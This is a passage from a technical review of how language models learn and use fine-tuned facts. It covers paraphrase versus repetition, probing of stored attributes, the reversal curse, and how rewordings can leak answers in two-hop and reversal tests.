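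The researchers graded every answer twice. Strict grading required the answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the relevant fact, such as that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C in reply to the question about the vessel. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on a repeated statement, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. The models trained by repetition often recalled the fact but stated it instead of answering the question. Training them eight times as long kept their answers to direct questions accurate but did not consistently improve their answers to other questions.

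The 24 varied examples in this comparison included questions with answers and a consequence of the fact in some scenario, so the models may have practised the skill under test. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a version with 24 examples that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, nearly as far as with the full set. A gap can also shrink because the lenient score drops, so this figure alone doesn't establish that the models became better at using facts. But it makes it unlikely that worked consequences account for most of the difference.

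Some of the difference may also come from the harm repetition does. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. When they taught a model twenty facts one after another by repetition, it could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. OLMo-2's collapse after twenty exposures fits the same pattern, as does GPT-3's better score after one pass than after five. A comparison between copies and paraphrases therefore measures both the benefit of variety and the damage from heavy repetition.

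### "Necessary and sufficient"

Berglund and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient" for out-of-context reasoning in their setup. The limit to their setup matters because models in the same paper and in others learned facts without any paraphrases.

In their Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained a description with no outlet attached, which matched one of the two versions. The researchers varied how often this description matched the TechNews version, then tested the model on the other 20 chatbots. When TechNews had matched every time, the model gave the TechNews version in 98% of cases. When it had matched 90% or 75% of the time, the model did so in 100% and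 92% of cases. At 50%, where neither outlet was more reliable, the model gave the TechNews version 60% of the time.

The training text for this experiment contained no paraphrases. GPT-3 still learned the descriptions, and it also inferred which outlet to follow for chatbots when the text didn't settle the matter. This inference is modest, but it shows that paraphrases aren't necessary for every kind of out-of-context reasoning. However, the model only had to name a chatbot's task, and the 40 other chatbots had given it practice with the form of the answer. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model could perform the task described by the more reliable outlet, but their early results were inconclusive.

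The three abilities these experiments test therefore need to be considered separately. Repetition is enough for recall, as the 99% accuracy on memorised biographies shows.

Rewording and reordering make extraction much easier, and Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of their models' internal states showed that varied biographies had tied the attributes more closely to the person's name. But models can learn extraction without either. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, with a single biography per person and no rewording. This took about four questions for every biography. They also found that the model answered questions about people with only one biography more accurately if other people in the training text had several. Qwen3 answered direct questions accurately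 after seeing a statement in only two formats, probably because it had already been trained extensively to answer questions, unlike a model trained from scratch on biographies.

Acting on a fact is harder than stating it. The model has to recall the fact without being asked for it, and must also be capable of the task. Berglund and colleagues found that with enough data, even their smallest GPT-3 model could state a chatbot's description in reply to prompts it had not seen in training. The small models improved much less at doing what the description said. This is partly because they were less capable of the tasks, since they also did worse when the prompt included the instruction.

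Paraphrases alone were enough for acting only in a weak sense. In the runs with both paraphrases and demonstrations, scores varied widely between chatbots. The largest GPT-3 model scored 100% as Quokka, 70% as Raccoon and 60% as Aardvark, but 0% as Pangolin. Quokka's task is to repeat a sentence given in its own description, which is closer to recall than to acting. A model that scored 100% as Quokka and 0% as the other six chatbots would average 14%, close to the 17% that paraphrases achieved without demonstrations. Quokka's share of that 17% is unknown because the breakdown doesn't cover that run. Even so, the 17% is weak evidence that paraphrases gave the model a general ability to act on what it had read.

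Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt. With the same training, the largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompt formats, so a low score in one format can reflect the format as much as the training.

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it, which weakens a common safeguard. When a model fails an inference test, an experimenter can ask the extraction question and, if the model answers correctly, conclude that it had learned the premises but failed to make the inference. The Qwen3 models trained by repetition would have passed this check. They could state the fact about Zorvathine but often could not apply it, and a different set of rewordings, which included no worked conclusions, removed most of the gap between stating and applying. Likewise, a model that correctly names Tarrow Labs but can't say where Orla Venn's company is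 based may need more wordings of the two premises before an experimenter can blame its inference.

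## Why varied wording helps, and substitutes for model-written paraphrases

A model can predict the next token well without linking a fact to the person it concerns. Varied wording probably helps by removing the easier ways to make the prediction. Researchers have tested part of this explanation by looking for facts inside trained models. Others have gotten some of the benefit of paraphrases without any newly written prose, which helps show what paraphrasing contributes. These methods also avoid the risk that a model will leak the answer while writing paraphrases.

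### What the loss rewards

Suppose that everything a model reads about Orla Venn is one short entry, repeated many times:

"Orla Venn was born in Marl. She studied chemistry. She founded Tarrow Labs."

Training raises the probability of "Tarrow" after "founded". The model can use any of the earlier text in the entry as a clue, and that text is the same each time. Either the name or the combination of Marl and chemistry is enough to identify the company, so the loss, −log p(Tarrow | all the tokens before it), can be equally low whichever clue the model relies on. But the question "Which company did Orla Venn start?" contains only the name, so a model that relied on Marl and chemistry will fail, even though it can recite the entry perfectly.

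More copies of the same entry don't correct this, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict the text. The model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The gradient's size therefore falls from 0.9 when p is 0.1 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so the weights may keep changing, but once the model can continue the entry, training does almost nothing to favour a better clue.

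Now suppose the model reads these instead:

- "Orla Venn started Tarrow Labs after studying chemistry."
- "A chemist from Marl, Orla Venn is the founder of Tarrow Labs."
- "It was Orla Venn who set up Tarrow Labs."

The words just before the company differ, and Marl and chemistry are often missing or appear only after it. Only "Orla Venn" precedes "Tarrow Labs" every time. A model that predicts the company from the name needs one association for all three sentences, instead of the three it would need if it relied on exact strings. A model could still memorise all three strings and reach an equally low loss. So the formula explains why linking the company to the name takes fewer associations, but experiments are needed to show whether models form that link.

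But all three sentences put the founder first, and *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that paraphrases in one direction don't help with the other.

### Where the model keeps the attribute

Allen-Zhu and Li investigated this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal state, the numbers the model computes at each token. The model itself stays almost entirely frozen, so a successful probe shows that the information was already there in a simple form.

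Allen-Zhu and Li fed the invented biographies to their trained models and probed six places in each text, one just before each attribute. At each place, the probe had to predict all the attributes still to come. In a model trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, against a baseline of 1.5%, until the token immediately before the employer, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model could produce the employer only after reading the birth date, birth city, university and major. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", in which the model infers from a person's birthday and university that the employer is Meta.

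With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six attributes at the first place, before the text had stated any of them. The same change in training text raised question-answering accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. The intermediate conditions show what made the attributes readable this early. The figures are the probe's accuracy on the first token of each attribute, at the first place.

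| What the model read about each person | Employer | Birth city |
|---|---|---|
| One biography | about 2% | 5.9% |
| Five wordings, same order | 5.5% | 44.6% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 97.0% | 58.0% |
| Five wordings, same order, full name in every sentence | 98.1% | 100% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% | 100% |

Rewording the biographies without shuffling their sentences did almost nothing to help the probe read the employer, which always came fifth. Using the full name in every sentence made the employer readable without any shuffling, so it seems to matter a great deal whether the name appears close to the attribute. The results in the shuffled rows look slightly better than they should, because in about one biography in six the probed attribute comes first, and the probe then sits right before it.

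Part of the information these probes read might come from the phrasing around the probed token. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed, for example, that a birth date could become easier to read after the words "was born on". They therefore ran a stricter version in which the model saw only a person's full name. Across the different kinds of training text, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers. This correlation doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads, but it is hard to see how a model could answer from the name alone if the name didn't lead to the attribute.

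Varying the text did not always tie an attribute to the person. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the sentences and shuffled their order, but always kept the employer just before the employer's city. The probe predicted the city much better after the model had read the employer. In their main data, where the employer fully determines the city, the city was also the attribute that fine-tuned models answered worst. Allen-Zhu and Li think the model attaches the city to the company rather than to the person. The experimenter wants this in the Orla Venn experiment, because if "Kesh" is stored with "Tarrow Labs" and "Tarrow Labs" with "Orla Venn", the two-hop question tests whether the model can join the two facts.

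The problem also occurs in models that don't predict text from left to right. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model in the style of BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It did poorly on most attributes even with varied biographies, because it tended to predict a hidden word from the word most closely related to it. When "Bellevue" was hidden, for example, "WA" was a better clue than the person's name.

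The effect of paraphrasing is less clear in larger models that learn from longer documents. Lee and colleagues compared the weights of OLMo-2 models before and after training and found that training on paraphrases changed them more than training on repeated originals. They suggest that some of this change comes from learning the different wordings. If so, paraphrasing doesn't simply replace many string-specific associations with one link, although results from the small biography models might suggest that it does. But this is their interpretation of the size of the weight changes, and they did not locate individual facts.

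### Restatements in the same document

A rewording may teach much less if it follows the original in the same document. Consider this text:

"Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs. It was Orla Venn who started Tarrow Labs."

By the second sentence, the model has "Tarrow Labs" in its context and can copy it. If copying raises the company's probability to 0.95, the push on its score is only 0.05. If the second sentence were in its own document, the model would have to get the company from its weights, and the push would be much larger. Lampinen and colleagues call this "a kind of 'explaining-away' phenomenon", in which the context already accounts for the information, so the model learns less from it.

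They proposed this to explain an experiment on splitting documents. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on their nonsense-word articles, which are 4 to 20 sentences long, and divided the articles in two ways. Independent splitting turns each sentence into a separate training example. Cumulative splitting produces one example that ends at each sentence and includes everything before it. When a language model had added rephrasings and inferences to the articles, splitting consistently improved the results. With the plain articles, it sometimes made them worse. (The caption to their plots has this the other way round, but in their main experiment they left the plain articles whole because splitting hurt.)

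Lampinen and colleagues measured the effect of splitting, but explaining-away is a conjecture, which they introduce with "may". They didn't report how probable the restated facts had become or how much the model learned from each sentence. Their prompts also asked for reversals and further conclusions, so splitting may have worked partly by making the model learn those statements better. The conjecture could be tested. If it is right, cumulative splitting should help less with restated facts than independent splitting, because cumulative splitting leaves the earlier statement in view.

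If a generator returns thirty rewordings in one reply, the experimenter should make each one a separate training example, which is easy to do. This also separates premises that the generator stated in neighbouring sentences, though not premises that it joined within a sentence. The drawback is that a sentence can lose context it depends on. For example, "It is based in Kesh" teaches a model nothing about Tarrow Labs without the sentence that named the company.

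### Templates

The oldest substitute for a generator is a list of sentences with blanks, or templates. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's, a person "developed her career at" a company. The person always comes before the attribute in their printed examples. For the Orla Venn experiment, a template might be "[Founder] is the person who started [company]". After reading it once, the experimenter knows the order of the names in every sentence it produces, however many founders there are.

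Templates give the experimenter more control over the training text than any other method. They rule out the passive sentence that would spoil a reversal test, as long as no template on the list is passive. They also rule out the phrase "the Kesh company", because they have no blank for a city.

Templates still produced the very high extraction scores on biographies, so extraction doesn't require free-flowing prose. Balesni and colleagues also successfully used templates to teach their models single facts. On this evidence, the important thing is to vary the words around the fact while keeping the name the same, which a list of fifty sentences can do.

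Fifty template sentences with one basic structure are less varied than three hundred sentences written by a language model. Templates are also awkward for facts that don't fit into two blanks, such as a description of how a chatbot behaves. And they can be wrong. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's templates states a person's employer by saying that she "had employment prospects at" the company, which doesn't mean she worked there. A reader can find and delete a bad template, but errors in model-written text are harder to remove. When Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama write biographies, they told it only that Hunter Bennett Kenny worked for Kohl's in Menomonee Falls, along with his education, birth date and origins. Llama added an internship with a senator and a home in Brooklyn. Errors like these differ from one text to the next, so someone has to check every text.

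### Rewording other facts

An experimenter could also leave the wording of the tested facts unchanged and reword facts about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave 100,000 people one biography each, then added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the other group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

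In the probes, the attributes were again closer to the names. So besides teaching a model the reworded facts, varied wording seems to teach it a way of storing facts of that kind, which the model then applies to facts it has read in only one wording.

This approach is attractive for preventing leaks because three hundred paraphrases about other founders and companies are unlikely to say that Orla Venn's company is in Kesh. But the evidence for it comes from models trained from scratch. GPT-3 had been trained on text about many real celebrities before anyone fine-tuned it on copies of chatbot descriptions, and it still couldn't act on those descriptions. Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of text differed in form. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from the WikiBook dataset, the model's English improved but its answers about people did not.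 The reworded facts probably have to resemble the tested ones closely, but how closely is an open question for large pretrained models.

### Changing the model's internal features

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, replaced most rewordings with noise inside the model. Their method, LaPael, uses an unusually strict definition of a paraphrase. It splits a sentence into the answer, y, and everything before it, x. For "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs", x is "Orla Venn founded" and y is "Tarrow Labs". Two sentences have "knowledge equivalence" if they contain the same knowledge. LaPael's paraphrases change x but keep y unchanged at the end of the sentence, and the generator's prompt includes an instruction to preserve y's capital letters.

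The passive, "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn", fails this requirement. "Orla Venn is the founder of the Kesh company Tarrow Labs" shouldn't count as equivalent either, because it also links the company to Kesh. But it ends in "Tarrow Labs", so a program that checks only the ending would accept it. Knowledge equivalence is therefore a good rule for reversal tests, where a program can enforce it, but in two-hop tests somebody still has to check x for Kesh.

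LaPael uses such paraphrases only to train small networks, called latent paraphrasers, which sit in the early layers of the model. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token at one of these layers. A latent paraphraser replaces it with

h ∘ [(1 − m)·1 + m·z],

where ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, z is random noise whose distribution depends on h, and m is a number between 0 and 1. If m is 0, the token passes through unchanged, and training pushes m towards 0 for names. Kang and colleagues run ten real paraphrases of a sentence through the model and record the mean and spread of its features at the end of x, just before it predicts y. They then train the noise so that the original sentence produces a similar mean and spread. The sentences in this step are about other facts. Afterwards, the model learns the new facts from their original wording, with the noise switched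 on.

LaPael compares well with real paraphrases. On one set of questions, Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave exactly the right answer to 66.3% of the questions after plain fine-tuning, 68.5% with ten paraphrases per document and 72.5% with LaPael. Adding real paraphrases to LaPael improved the result further. But Kang and colleagues had made each training document by turning a test question and its answer into a statement, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller". This is the easiest kind of extraction, which is why plain fine-tuning did so well. On ordinary Wikipedia passages, LaPael improved on plain fine-tuning by only 2.3 points, from 16.7% to 19.0%.

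One of their control runs, which replaced the learned noise with ordinary Gaussian noise in the same position, is more informative about why paraphrasing works. On a second set of questions, learned noise gave 84.1% exact answers and Gaussian noise gave 83.5%. Learned noise was clearly better on a score that gives credit for partial answers, with 93.7% against 90.3%. So imitating real paraphrases did help, but much of the benefit came from the model never processing quite the same input twice.

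Because LaPael adds no text about the tested facts, it can't introduce a held-out inference or put names in a new order. Kang and colleagues say it can't overcome the reversal curse, which is an advantage in an experiment that tests for it. However, LaPael doesn't vary the training targets, so the model still learns to produce only the original words in the original order. LaPael may also be a poor choice for two-hop questions in which one fact is real and the model has already learned it. When Kang and colleagues tested the model on the birthplaces of famous people, methods that taught new facts better often made it forget more old ones.

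### Corrupting the input

A simpler method, used in *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026), replaces a random share of the input tokens during training but leaves the prediction targets unchanged. The model might read "Orla Venn irrigation" and still have to predict "Tarrow". The method draws new replacements on every pass through the text.

If s is the original text and s̃ the corrupted version, the loss becomes the sum of −log p(sₜ | s̃ before t). Pulivarthi and colleagues point out that this equals the ordinary loss plus another sum,

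log p(sₜ | s before t) − log p(sₜ | s̃ before t).

The added part measures how much the model's confidence drops when its input is damaged. Training therefore penalises a model that can predict the company only after one exact string. If each word in "Orla Venn founded" is one token with a 15% chance of replacement, the verb is replaced and the name left intact in about 11% of passes (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15). Those passes train the model to predict the company from the name without the usual verb. Some other passes replace part of the name, which is less useful.

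Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on four small collections of documents and asked it questions about them. With plain training, the model scored 17.6% on average. Replacing tokens with random ones raised the score to 27.7%, and replacing them with a mask, a token that marks a gap, raised it to 25.9%. Two more elaborate ways of choosing the replacements scored lower.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the model. Random replacement raised the average by only 0.7 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.5 for Llama 2, and even the best variant for each added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Corruption therefore helps, but experimenters should not expect a ten-point improvement from it.

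Pulivarthi and colleagues think the method works by preventing overfitting. On a collection about 24 fictitious companies, loss on the validation questions reached its lowest point within seven passes of plain training and then rose sharply, but it stayed stable with corruption. This fits Lee and colleagues' account of paraphrasing.

The same collection suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Mistral scored 13.6% after plain training, 27.6% with masking, and 27.4% with paraphrases that made the text almost five times as long. With both, it scored 43.4%. If paraphrases and masking only prevented the same overfitting, they should have been partly redundant, as paraphrases and large batches were for Lee and colleagues. Instead, the combined gain was slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, which were about 14 points each. Real paraphrases must add something that masked copies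 of one sentence lack, perhaps verbs and sentence structures closer to those in the questions. Pulivarthi and colleagues accept that corruption doesn't fully replace paraphrasing.

Their test questions are mostly direct, such as where a company has its headquarters, so they don't show whether corruption makes a fact usable in an inference. But the method is clearly better for avoiding leaks, because the targets are always the experimenter's own words in their original order, with no passive sentence or phrase about Kesh added.

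Masking could still create a shortcut if both premises are in one training example. Suppose the model reads "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs. Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh" with both mentions of the company masked. It then has to predict "Kesh" with "Orla Venn" as the only visible name, which is the direct link a two-hop test has to exclude. If each word is a token with a 15% chance of being masked, masking hides both mentions in about one pass in 2,000. One of the variants masks whole keyword phrases, which at the same rate would hide both mentions in about one pass in 44. The experimenter can prevent this by keeping the premises in separate training examples and checking that the training software doesn't pack short documents back together.

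## Paraphrases that state the relation in reverse

Adding reversed paraphrases to the training text can take a model from always getting a question wrong to almost always getting it right. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues measured both extremes in one experiment. They had GPT-4 invent people with distinctive descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and assigned them at random to three groups of thirty. The training text always gave the name before the description for one group, and the description before the name for another. For the third group, separate documents gave the facts in each order, in case the model could learn from them that such statements work both ways.

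Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order that its group used. GPT-4 wrote them by filling in templates that fixed the order but left some of the wording open. For example, "Ever heard of [name]? They're the person who [description]" puts the name first, and "The [description] is called [name]" puts it last. Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on all 3,600 documents and tested it with ten new wordings per fact.

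| Order in the training text | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The last column shows how much a reversed paraphrase could matter. Both groups of people faced the same kind of question, and chance decided who was in which group, so word order explains the difference between 0% and 96.7%. (The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

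The model wasn't close to the right answer in the 0% condition, either. Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training text, in four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any run. They also trained the smallest model on 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases of each. It still scored 0.0% on reversals, so more paraphrases in the original order don't help. GPT-3 could reverse the same statements almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, so the logic wasn't too hard for it.

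The facts that appeared in both orders didn't help the model reverse the others. Suppose an experimenter finds a few reversed sentences in her data after training, such as "Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn". If each one mostly leaks only the answer to its own question, she can drop those questions and keep the rest of the test.

### Why the reverse direction gets no practice

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work through the mathematics for a simplified language model with one attention layer. Let Y(B, A) be the amount by which seeing token A raises the model's score for B as the next token. Suppose the model trains on a text in which A comes before B. The loss for predicting B is −log p(B), and its derivative with respect to Y(B, A) is

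−β(1 − p(B)),

where β is the share of the model's attention that goes to A. The derivative is negative, so each training step raises Y(B, A) and makes B more likely after A. A question in the other direction depends on Y(A, B). The derivative with respect to that number is exactly zero, because B was not yet in the context when the model predicted it. If the text consists only of A and B, and these numbers start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1 as training continues. The probability of A after B stays at 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is the same as a blind guess.

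Real models have many layers that share information in ways this proof ignores, but their scores look similar. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three left-to-right models on facts about entities, each stated in one order. Llama 3.1 scored 87.3% in the trained direction and 2.8% in reverse, Qwen 2.5 scored 89.8% and 2.3%, and the newer Qwen 3.5 scored 100% and 0%. LLaDA, a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, scored 92.3% and 81.5%. A correct reversal is therefore a reason to search the training text for a leak if it comes from an ordinary left-to-right model that has to answer immediately, but it is not a sign of a leak in a model like LLaDA.

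### Which name comes first

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on their invented biographies, which begin with the person's name. In the easiest version of the task, which they call inverse search, the question gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and asks only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the training text included such questions and answers about half of the people and the test covered the other half. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, which had worked well for extraction, didn't help.

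One of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, which repeats the full name at the start of every sentence, helps clarify what counts as a reversal. From the second sentence on, the name comes after some of the person's attributes, but the model still couldn't get from the attributes to the name. Accuracy improved only when they put attributes before the *first* mention of the name, for example by opening a biography with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and giving the name in the next sentence. They add that this is then no longer inverse search, since the text already gives the information in the same order as the question.

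A likely reason is that once a name is in the context, the model can predict it again by copying it, without connecting it to a birth date. So the experimenter should check which entity comes first in each training example, not only in each sentence.

Splitting documents into sentences can create reversals. Berglund and colleagues describe a text that says Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and then starts its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". When both sentences are in the same training example, the second probably leaks little, because the model can copy her name from the first. But if the experimenter makes every sentence a separate example, the model has to predict her name from the description alone, which is a complete reversal. Splitting has other advantages, but anyone who does it should check the word order afterwards.

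Outside these experiments, the effect is easiest to see in texts that people rarely reword. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after each one. It gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

### Showing the model both orders

If the problem is lack of practice, training on a fact in both orders should fix it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. Statements about relatives always had the form "A is the father of B", while statements about jobs came in both orders, such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". The models were much less accurate in the reverse direction on questions about relatives, but almost equally accurate in both directions on questions about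 jobs.

A simple change of possessive therefore coincided with the gap almost disappearing. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-3, though, because the two kinds of fact differ in more than word order. A statement about relatives links two invented three-part names, while a statement about a job links a name to one of 300 real occupations. Recall accuracy also peaked above 95% for jobs, compared with about 50% for relatives.

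Zhu and colleagues also separated two things that usually change together, the order of the names and the direction of the relation. After reading "A is the father of B", a model can face either of these questions:

- "Who is the son of A?" This uses a new relation word, but A still comes before B.
- "Who is the father of B?" This uses the trained relation word, but B now comes before A.

After seeing matching father and son statements about other families, the models in the best runs correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the first. They did much worse on questions like the second. So the models could handle the change from "father" to "son" but had trouble with the order of the names.

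In a reversal test, a paraphrase that looks almost the same as the premise can leak the answer, while one that looks very different can be safe. "A has a son called B" is safe because it keeps the names in the same order, even though it changes the relation word. "B's father is A" keeps the relation word but reverses the names, which gives away the answer.

### How ordinary rewording changes the order

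English has many ways to reverse the order of two names in a sentence without changing its meaning, and writers use them often. In the table, "Marl" is a second invented city.

| Device | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs. | Tarrow Labs was founded by Orla Venn. |
| Apposition | Orla Venn, the founder of Tarrow Labs, studied chemistry. | The founder of Tarrow Labs, Orla Venn, studied chemistry. |
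| Possessive | Orla Venn's company is Tarrow Labs. | Tarrow Labs's founder is Orla Venn. |
| Opening phrase | Orla Venn moved abroad after founding Tarrow Labs. | After founding Tarrow Labs, Orla Venn moved abroad. |
| Comparative | Kesh is larger than Marl. | Marl is smaller than Kesh. |

Telling the generator to avoid the passive would prevent only one of these reversals. Appositions and possessives can't simply be banned, because each can put the names in either order. The instruction has to specify the order of the names, which a program can then check.

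A reversal in an opening phrase is probably the easiest to miss, because the sentence seems to be about something else. Berglund and colleagues used one deliberately in a description-first template, "Known for being [description], [name] now enjoys a quiet life". A generator that varies how its sentences start could easily produce the same structure by accident.

Some prompts ask for reversals outright. Lampinen and colleagues' prompt for single sentences, which includes the sample answer "zax are shorter than trillips", asks for "possible novel statements and rephrasings". Three of the six sample answers in its two worked examples put the two things in the opposite order from the original. A generator that copied this pattern would reverse about half of its sentences.

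### Augmentation that repairs reversals

Lampinen and colleagues used that prompt to prepare training data for tests that included reversals. In the simplest test, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a hundred nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appeared in ten training examples with different openings, such as "Did you know that". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The correct choice has the same form as "zax are shorter than trillips", so a generator that followed its example would write the test answers into the training data. Fine-tuning with the generator's additions beat both plain fine-tuning and putting the whole training set in the model's prompt.

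The generator's additions helped most on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. The model read a description and chose the right name from four options. It scored almost 100% with the additions but close to zero with plain fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the plainly fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always preferred names it had practised producing, whatever the description said. These were the wrong names, because the celebrities in the test had only appeared at the start of statements about them. A reversed paraphrase therefore both links the description to the name and gives the model practice in producing that name. Practice alone might raise the score from zero to about 25%, which an experimenter could mistake for the beginning of an ability to reverse facts.

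Plain fine-tuning did better on the nonsense-word articles about animals and objects, where the model answered reversals somewhat above chance without any text from a generator. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the articles supported the answer. Suppose a model has learned that birds include eagles, and must now say what kind of thing an eagle is. If it has also read that eagles have wings, it may infer from the wings that an eagle is a bird. A correct answer reached this way would show that the model can connect facts, but not that it can reverse one.

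### Strict reversals

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) tests these two kinds of reversal separately. In a "non-strict" reversal, the model can reach the answer through other facts it was trained on, while in a "strict" reversal it must reverse a statement it has learned. Chaudhry and Lampinen had both worked on the earlier study, but this time they compared augmentation with a new method of their own, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write out long chains of recalled facts, or "thinking", before it answers.

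They simplified the nonsense world of animals and objects to seven categories and made fifty copies of it with different names, which gave 350 categories. From these they produced 7,140 training documents. They then built a second set of facts with the same size and structure, but with new names and mostly different kinds of properties. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on the documents from both sets. The generator's added text and the reinforcement learning questions covered only the first set, so the second could show whether a method had taught the model something general.

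The test asked the model to list every correct completion of a statement. The main score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that it lists. Some of the correct answers had been in the training documents, so a model could get a reasonable F1 while missing the reversed fact. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the held-out answers the model listed, and reached similar conclusions. Models trained with plain or augmented fine-tuning did poorly at producing complete lists, so the researchers also trained them with reinforcement learning, but without the thinking.

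On the first body of facts, thinking clearly beat augmentation on non-strict reversals, but augmentation beat both thinking and plain fine-tuning on strict reversals. Chaudhry and colleagues write that this gain was "most likely due to the exact replication of test queries in the training set". Their generator had access to the whole training set and had apparently produced the same statements that the test asked for.

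On the second set of facts, the augmented model no longer did better than the plainly fine-tuned one, and thinking worked better than augmentation even on strict reversals.

This result is consistent with a leak but doesn't establish one on its own. Nobody had reworded the second body of facts, so the model could also have lost a legitimate benefit of rewording, such as learning the facts more thoroughly. The GPT-3 results make that explanation unlikely for strict reversals, since a hundred paraphrases per fact in the original order left the score at 0.0%. Reversed statements are the only thing known to help, and the generator could have produced them. A leak is therefore the most likely explanation, though removing the reversed sentences from the augmented text and training again would test it more directly.

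Chaudhry and colleagues also ran their method on the invented celebrities, but without augmentation, because adding direct reversals "would explicitly leak the test distribution during training". Every test question in that dataset is a strict reversal, so text that helps the model must more or less contain the answer. One of the main results of the earlier study by Lampinen and colleagues was a near-perfect score from augmented fine-tuning on the same celebrities. The two choices are compatible because Lampinen and colleagues wanted to make a model answer reversed questions, while Chaudhry and colleagues wanted to find out what a model can work out for itself. They couldn't have found that out by training it on the reversals.

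### Answering a reversal without reversing anything

Without augmentation, the plainly fine-tuned model couldn't name the celebrities even with 16 attempts per question. The thinking model sometimes could, though it did much worse than a model with the dataset in its prompt.

One question described a record-breaking free-diver who had swum with the Kraken. The model answered correctly by recalling more than twenty people one by one, along with what each was known for, until it reached Dominic Mullins, who matched. Every step went from a name to a description, the direction it had trained on. So a correct answer from a model that is allowed to think isn't evidence that it can reverse a fact, even if the training text has no leak.

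This kind of search works only if the model can produce the right name. To make sure it could, Chaudhry and colleagues added 120 training examples in which the model had to produce a random name from the dataset, with no description. Such examples are useful in reversal tests generally because they remove one cause of failure, lack of practice in producing the names, without revealing which description goes with which name.

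Thinking can also cause a new kind of leak. During reinforcement learning, a model may write a held-out fact in its chain of thought and then get a reward for the answer. The reward makes the whole chain more likely, including the held-out fact, so the model trains on a sentence that wasn't in the training text. To keep this from affecting the second body of facts, Chaudhry and colleagues started questions about each body with a different phrase, which kept the model's chain of thought on that body. They didn't do this with the celebrities, but they argue that the omission made little difference because the celebrity score was very close to the score for strict reversals on the second body of facts.

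### Reversing on purpose

A reversed sentence is a problem only if the experiment tests reversal. If the goal is just to teach a model who founded Tarrow Labs, including one is a good idea. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* turns this into a general method in which a model trains on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with chosen parts such as names kept intact in the backward version. "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" would become "Tarrow Labs founded Orla Venn", which is false but trains the model to go from the company to the founder. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation.

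The method also shows that text can leak the answer without being grammatical or true. Training on the backward text gives a model practice in the order the test requires, so the model's success doesn't show whether it could have reversed the forward text on its own.

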